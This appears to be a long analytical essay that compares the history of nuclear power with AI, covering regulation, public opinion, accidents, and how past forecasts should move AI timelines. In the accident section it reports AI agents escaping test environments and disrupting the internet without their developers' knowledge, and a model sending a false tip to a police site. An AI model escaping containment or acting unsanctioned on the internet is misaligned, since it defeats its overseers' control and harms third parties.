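| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
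|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams, internal controls, outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A federal regulator, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Binding | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
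| European Union's AI Act | Binding | Documentation for general models; risk assessment and incident reports for the largest |
| China's measures on generative AI | Binding | Security assessment and registration of public services |

The three federal proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

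The European rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, do not require a licence before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. China's measures, in force since August 2023, come closer to licensing, but they cover services offered to the public and not internal research. The Chinese regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025, so the registration requirement has not kept many products off the market.

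None of these binding rules has yet stopped a major AI technology. Their nearest nuclear parallel is the construction permit, and the MONITOR Act would in effect require one for models. The AEC took an average of 10.5 months to process the permits utilities applied for in 1966. At METR's doubling rate, the time horizon of the best models grows about 7.5-fold in that time, so a model delayed that long could be obsolete on release if rivals abroad kept developing theirs. Delay could therefore hurt an AI company more than it hurt a utility, because a reactor was still worth having a year late.

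Rule changes partway through a project would probably disrupt AI less than they disrupted nuclear power. Nuclear builders had to tear out finished steel and pipes when requirements changed. An AI company can often meet a new requirement by retraining a model or adding a filter, and send the corrected version to every user at once. A new rule about a data centre's noise, water or power supply is closer to the nuclear case, because complying requires altering a building.

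Two other issues from the nuclear system have already arisen for AI: the government's dual role and liability. Like the AEC, the Trump administration both promotes and oversees the industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes a president who supports rapid building of data centres and plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. On liability, the Price-Anderson Act protected reactor makers, whereas the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

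### A wary public that uses the product

Americans tend to view AI negatively. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent that it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A 32-country Ipsos survey found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

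These answers have not stopped people from using AI. An acceptance failure requires people who can refuse a technology and do, as the villagers of Point Hope and the voters of Austria did. Someone who worries about AI but still uses a chatbot every day is not refusing it. Electricity customers, by contrast, could object to a reactor without giving up anything they used.

Many residents have refused data centres. By the research project Data Center Watch's count, local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In Memphis, residents and the civil rights organisation NAACP objected to the gas turbines that powered xAI's site. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that by the 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties were campaigning against rising electricity bills that they blamed on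 data centres.

The closest parallel is the local fight over a power station, such as the one at Bodega Bay. But users seldom notice where a model runs, so a company that can't build a data center in one county can build it in another county or country. The gas engineers in Colorado didn't have that option, because they had to work where the gas was. Local opposition is therefore more likely to raise the cost of AI than to stop it, unless it becomes national policy. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, but it has not become law.

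### What an AI accident could do

Reactor accidents affected nuclear power very differently from country to country. In the United States, the industry was in trouble well before Three Mile Island. After Fukushima, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and had no nuclear power for almost two years from September 2013. Germany and Italy gave up nuclear power after accidents abroad, while France and South Korea kept most of their reactors running. Accidents did the most damage to the industry where the public was already hostile and the country had other sources of electricity.

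AI has already had small accidents, and people went on using it much as before. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that groups of AI agents from leading companies had escaped their test environments and caused disruption on the internet, often without the companies' knowledge, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

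An accident that killed many people could well have a larger effect. One of the two conditions, hostile opinion, already exists in the United States, and members of Congress have drafted laws that would let the government block a model. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so a fault in one copy is a reason to distrust all of them, just as a fault in one reactor was a reason to distrust every plant of that type. A company could also withdraw a model from its own data centres within hours, far faster than Japan closed its reactors.

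Other features of AI would weaken the reaction. No government can recall a model whose files are already public, because anybody may have a copy. Businesses that have reorganised their work around AI may have no ready substitute, whereas German utilities could replace nuclear power with coal. Rival powers might also keep developing AI, as the Soviet Union kept building reactors after Three Mile Island.

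The cause of an AI accident may also be hard to establish. In April 1986, radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station more than a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl, revealing the accident within two days. By contrast, the false tip in Philadelphia looked like any other message, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report its source.

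## How far should the nuclear record move AI timelines?

Most of the obstacles in the nuclear record delayed the use of machines that already worked. They are a good reason to push back deployment timelines for AI (when it will change the economy), but a much weaker reason to push back capability timelines (when it will first be able to do the work). How far to move either timeline depends on what the forecaster has already allowed for.

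### Have AI forecasters been too optimistic?

Confident experts overestimated nuclear technology. That is a reason to discount confident experts on AI, and so to expect longer timelines, only if AI forecasters err in the same direction as the AEC did. Their own record goes back almost seventy years and is better evidence of how they err than the nuclear record is.

Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts by reading histories of the field and tracing famous predictions to their original sources. Some early forecasts were as bad as their reputation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and tackling the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine"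 to about 1994, give or take ten years.

But later writers exaggerated this optimism. In 1960, Simon made his best-known forecast, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a colleague accused the reporter of inventing other quotations.

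A 1972 survey is better evidence of what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later. No such computer existed in 2022, so most respondents were too optimistic, though nearly three-quarters had expected it to take more than 20 years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks.

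He drew no strong conclusions from the individual forecasts because about 70 per cent of the 65 in the best-known collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also found that critics at the time varied in quality. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the 1960s largely for the right reasons, while the librarian Mortimer Taube relied on a weak argument from mathematical logic.

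Recent AI forecasts mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most, and AI experts were also too cautious.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
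|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026; formal validation is pending |
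| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

These errors are not independent, because many came from the same doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Eighteen months is also a short period. But the results contradict a general rule that AI experts promise too much. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

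Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, but they were broadly right that the wider economy would not yet change much. The nuclear record would have supported their caution about the economy, but nothing in it would have indicated that their capability forecasts were too slow.

### Can institutions hold back a technology that works?

A different argument is that institutions can stall a useful technology for decades. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger writes that no nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened in the United States until 2023. He says regulators tightened the rules until new plants became uneconomical, while other industries kept the economy growing. The halt happened without the nuclear war or economic collapse that somebody hearing of it in 1978 might have expected. He thinks AI could stall in much the same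 way, without a world police state to enforce the ban.

Slower growth in electricity demand did more than regulation to keep nuclear capacity below the forecasts, and regulation was not the binding obstacle in any of the twelve failed nuclear forecasts. Heninger therefore overstates the effect of regulation. A government that wanted to stall AI might have to do so without a similar slowdown in demand.

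He also argues that when one country suppresses a centre of innovation, the work seldom moves abroad. The history of reactors partly supports this. China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that ran at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969, and its pebble-bed reactor follows the design of a German reactor that started in 1967. Yet China has built dozens of ordinary power reactors, so American rules may have slowed the invention of new designs worldwide without preventing other countries from using existing ones.

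Heninger adds other examples, including geoengineering, which opponents have kept from reaching even the research stage, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He accepts that most technologies never face such restrictions. His list shows that long stalls are possible but not how often they happen, because he collected cases in which resistance worked. Biological weapons are a mixed case even by his account, since the Soviet Union kept developing them after signing a treaty against them.

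He concedes that AI researchers can work remotely, that finished systems are easy to transfer as software, and that adopting them could bring a large economic advantage. But only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip production, and training a leading model takes enough hardware to be noticeable. The historical pauses he found lasted about 50 years.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later worked at Epoch AI, once found it hard to see how AI could transform the world within fifty years. His reasons were that technologies usually take decades to spread after their invention, that people overestimate how general recent progress is, as they did when computers learned to play chess, and that regulation would slow AI, as it had slowed nuclear energy.

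These reasons apply to almost any technology, including smartphones and reusable rockets, and none of them supports a figure of fifty years in particular. Someone who had made the same fifty-year forecast forty years earlier would by then have expected the transformation within ten years. Two of the three reasons concern the spread of AI rather than its invention. Only the point about generality bears directly on capability, and it doesn't depend on nuclear history.

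Barnett has since shortened his timeline considerably. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for American economic growth above 5 per cent a year as 2035 to 2040. His colleague Ege Erdil expected it in 2055 to 2060, partly because AI still failed at simple tasks that depend on context. Both are deployment timelines, since such growth would require businesses to use AI widely.

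### Is the comparison too weak to use?

A sceptic could reject both arguments by arguing that AI is too unlike nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They compare early attempts to control the two technologies, great-power rivalry, international bodies such as the IAEA, and domestic safety regulation. These four subjects do not include predicting when a technology will arrive or spread.

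The differences Hatz lists still matter for forecasting. AI has uses throughout the economy, it is software and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, and it changes very quickly. The review also cites a warning from Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the early proposals for international control of nuclear technology, that the nuclear case is a sample of one.

Hatz still defends the comparison because nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides examples of failed policies to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of this requires the technologies to be closely alike, and even learning that a nuclear policy would not suit AI is useful. This is a good defence of the analogy for policy research but not for forecasting, because a base rate is informative only if the new case resembles the old ones in whatever decided their outcome,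 and each relevant difference weakens it.

A better reply to the sceptic is that the nuclear rates resemble those from much broader collections of forecasts. Someone who refuses to compare AI with reactors would still start from a 15 to 35 per cent chance that a promised technology will be in wide use by a date more than ten years away. But this reply also implies that nuclear history adds little to the estimate. The history is mainly useful for showing at what stage the projects failed.

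### Capability inside the laboratory

Fission went from discovery to a chain reaction in four years, to a bomb in less than seven and to a submarine in sixteen. Fission took about fifty years to supply a fifth of American electricity, and its share has stayed near that level since. In 1939, a long timeline would have been badly wrong for the first reactor but right for cheap nuclear electricity.

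In the early successes, the wartime government and the Navy developed reactors for their own use, so they did not need customers, a competitive price or a public hearing. AI companies are in a similar position when they use AI to do research. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which would come roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using the AI. A company could reach that point before selling the system to anyone.

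The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI can advance so far inside a laboratory. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. If they are right, anything that slows adoption also slows progress in capability. *Lab vs. Life* also gives the opposing view, that developers can improve skills such as coding in the laboratory and that those skills may carry over to other work.

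AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that deployment is already fast. Its example is the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, went offline briefly and soon had millions of users again. This is good evidence that companies will release unreliable products, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption will be slow for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, such as those medical devices perform.

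Even if laboratories can work without public feedback, obstacles to public use could reduce their funding. Sales and investment pay for the chips, and both would shrink if businesses could not use the results. Heninger expects progress in algorithms to slow dramatically during a long pause as capital and talent move to other industries. Residents who block a data centre also affect research, because customers and researchers share the same machines. A company short of capacity could serve fewer customers and keep the chips for its own experiments, but not for long if it needs the customers' money.

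These effects would take years to build up, so they matter less if capable AI arrives soon. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that by 2035 unemployment could be in double digits, public feeling about AI could be very strong, and regulation that seems extreme today could be acceptable. Public resistance is therefore a better reason to give some weight to very late dates than to move every date back equally.

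### An illustrative adjustment

The illustrative numbers below start from a forecast in Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, of a 50 per cent chance that AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. Suppose a naive forecaster accepts this and assumes that wide use always follows exactly ten years later. That forecaster must also give a 50 per cent chance of wide use by 2044.

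Seven of the ten nuclear devices worked, and two of those seven were in use as forecast. By the rule of succession, a device that works then has a chance of (2 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 33 per cent, of being in wide use on time, and a 67 per cent chance of delay. Call the chance of delay d, and let t be the chance that an obstacle to public use also holds up the developers. The adjusted probabilities are

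capability by 2034 = 0.5 × (1 − d × t)

wide use by 2044 = 0.5 × (1 − d)

| Treatment | Capability by 2034 | Wide use by 2044 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 50% | 50% |
| Delay to deployment only (t = 0) | 50% | 17% |
| One obstacle in four also delays developers (t = 0.25) | 42% | 17% |
| Every obstacle also delays developers (t = 1) | 17% | 17% |
| Separate, equally likely delays to each | 17% | 6% |

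The choice of t greatly changes the capability forecast but does not change the forecast of wide use, because an obstacle that delays both should count only once. Multiplying by the nuclear rate twice, as in the last row, assumes that AI would face two unrelated delays.

There is little reason to set t near one, since naval reactors succeeded without a commercial market. It is also unclear whether the nuclear rate should reduce the 50 per cent at all, because the nuclear forecasters mostly made unqualified promises, whereas somebody who says 50 per cent has already allowed for failure. A delay also lowers the probability less for later dates. Alexander gives a 75 per cent chance that the capability will exist by 2045. If every obstacle delayed developers by ten years, that would fall only to about 60 per cent.

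The adjustment to deployment is large for the naive forecaster but small for Alexander. He separately estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this gap will be shorter than ten years, partly because personal computers took about twenty years to spread and AI has so far spread faster. The same simple calculation puts his chance of wide use at 25 per cent, and switching to the nuclear rate would lower it to 17 per cent.

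The evidence is too weak to justify even that change. With two successes in seven cases, the 90 per cent range for the nuclear rate runs from 11 to 60 per cent, which puts the probability of wide use by 2044 between 6 and 30 per cent. The true range is wider because the cases are not independent. Alexander's estimate falls well inside it, so the nuclear record gives little reason to revise a forecast that already considers the problem of deployment, though it can correct one that ignores deployment.

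### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has some of the shortest timelines. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported the same month that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

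AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved closer during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in August. By contrast, the nuclear aircraft's first flight was still about five years away after a decade of work. But some years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace nearly all remote workers was 2027, and he later pushed it back.

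The November forecast rests on several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them draw on what AI companies say about their own productivity. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic influenced the forecasters most, and outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind it. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of the acceleration implied by this estimate below 4 per cent.

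Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), based on a panel survey in April and May 2026. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years. He recommends planning for the whole range, because even Kokotajlo, whose median at the time was 2030, gave a one in ten chance of a date more than 25 years away.

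The forecasts also differ in what they predict. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, criticises the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for predicting "AGI 2027" without a definition that could be used to score it. The expert panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes this to mean AI that could automate much remote white-collar work if regulation did not prevent it.

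| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date | Treatment of regulation and public resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Anthropic, in Redwood Research | Ability to do most remote white-collar work | Early 2027 | Leaves out legal limits on use |
| *State of AI Report*, in Lee | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Unclear without a definition |
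| Astral Codex Ten | Ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 | Covers it in a separate estimate of the diffusion gap |
| Ord, in Forethought | AI that transforms the world | Median 2038 | Discusses it without giving it a number |
| Expert panel, in Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | Median 2050 | Not part of the definition |

Only Alexander gives a separate estimate for the stage at which most nuclear forecasts failed. He calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer diffusion gap and attributes to it almost all of his probability that the gap exceeds ten years. He also notes that regulation delayed the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years, and that some jobs will not need government approval.

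The condition on Lifland and colleagues' forecast matters because they want governments and companies to violate it. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A reader who accepts a 50 per cent chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 without a pause, but sees a 10 per cent chance of a pause that would prevent it, should lower the forecast to 45 per cent. Alexander thinks that even if the United States wanted a pause and approached China today, negotiations would have only a 15 per cent chance of producing a well-designed one.

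Nuclear history gives little reason to expect such an agreement quickly. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz reports that it failed amid Cold War tension, excessive secrecy and Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance. The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima.
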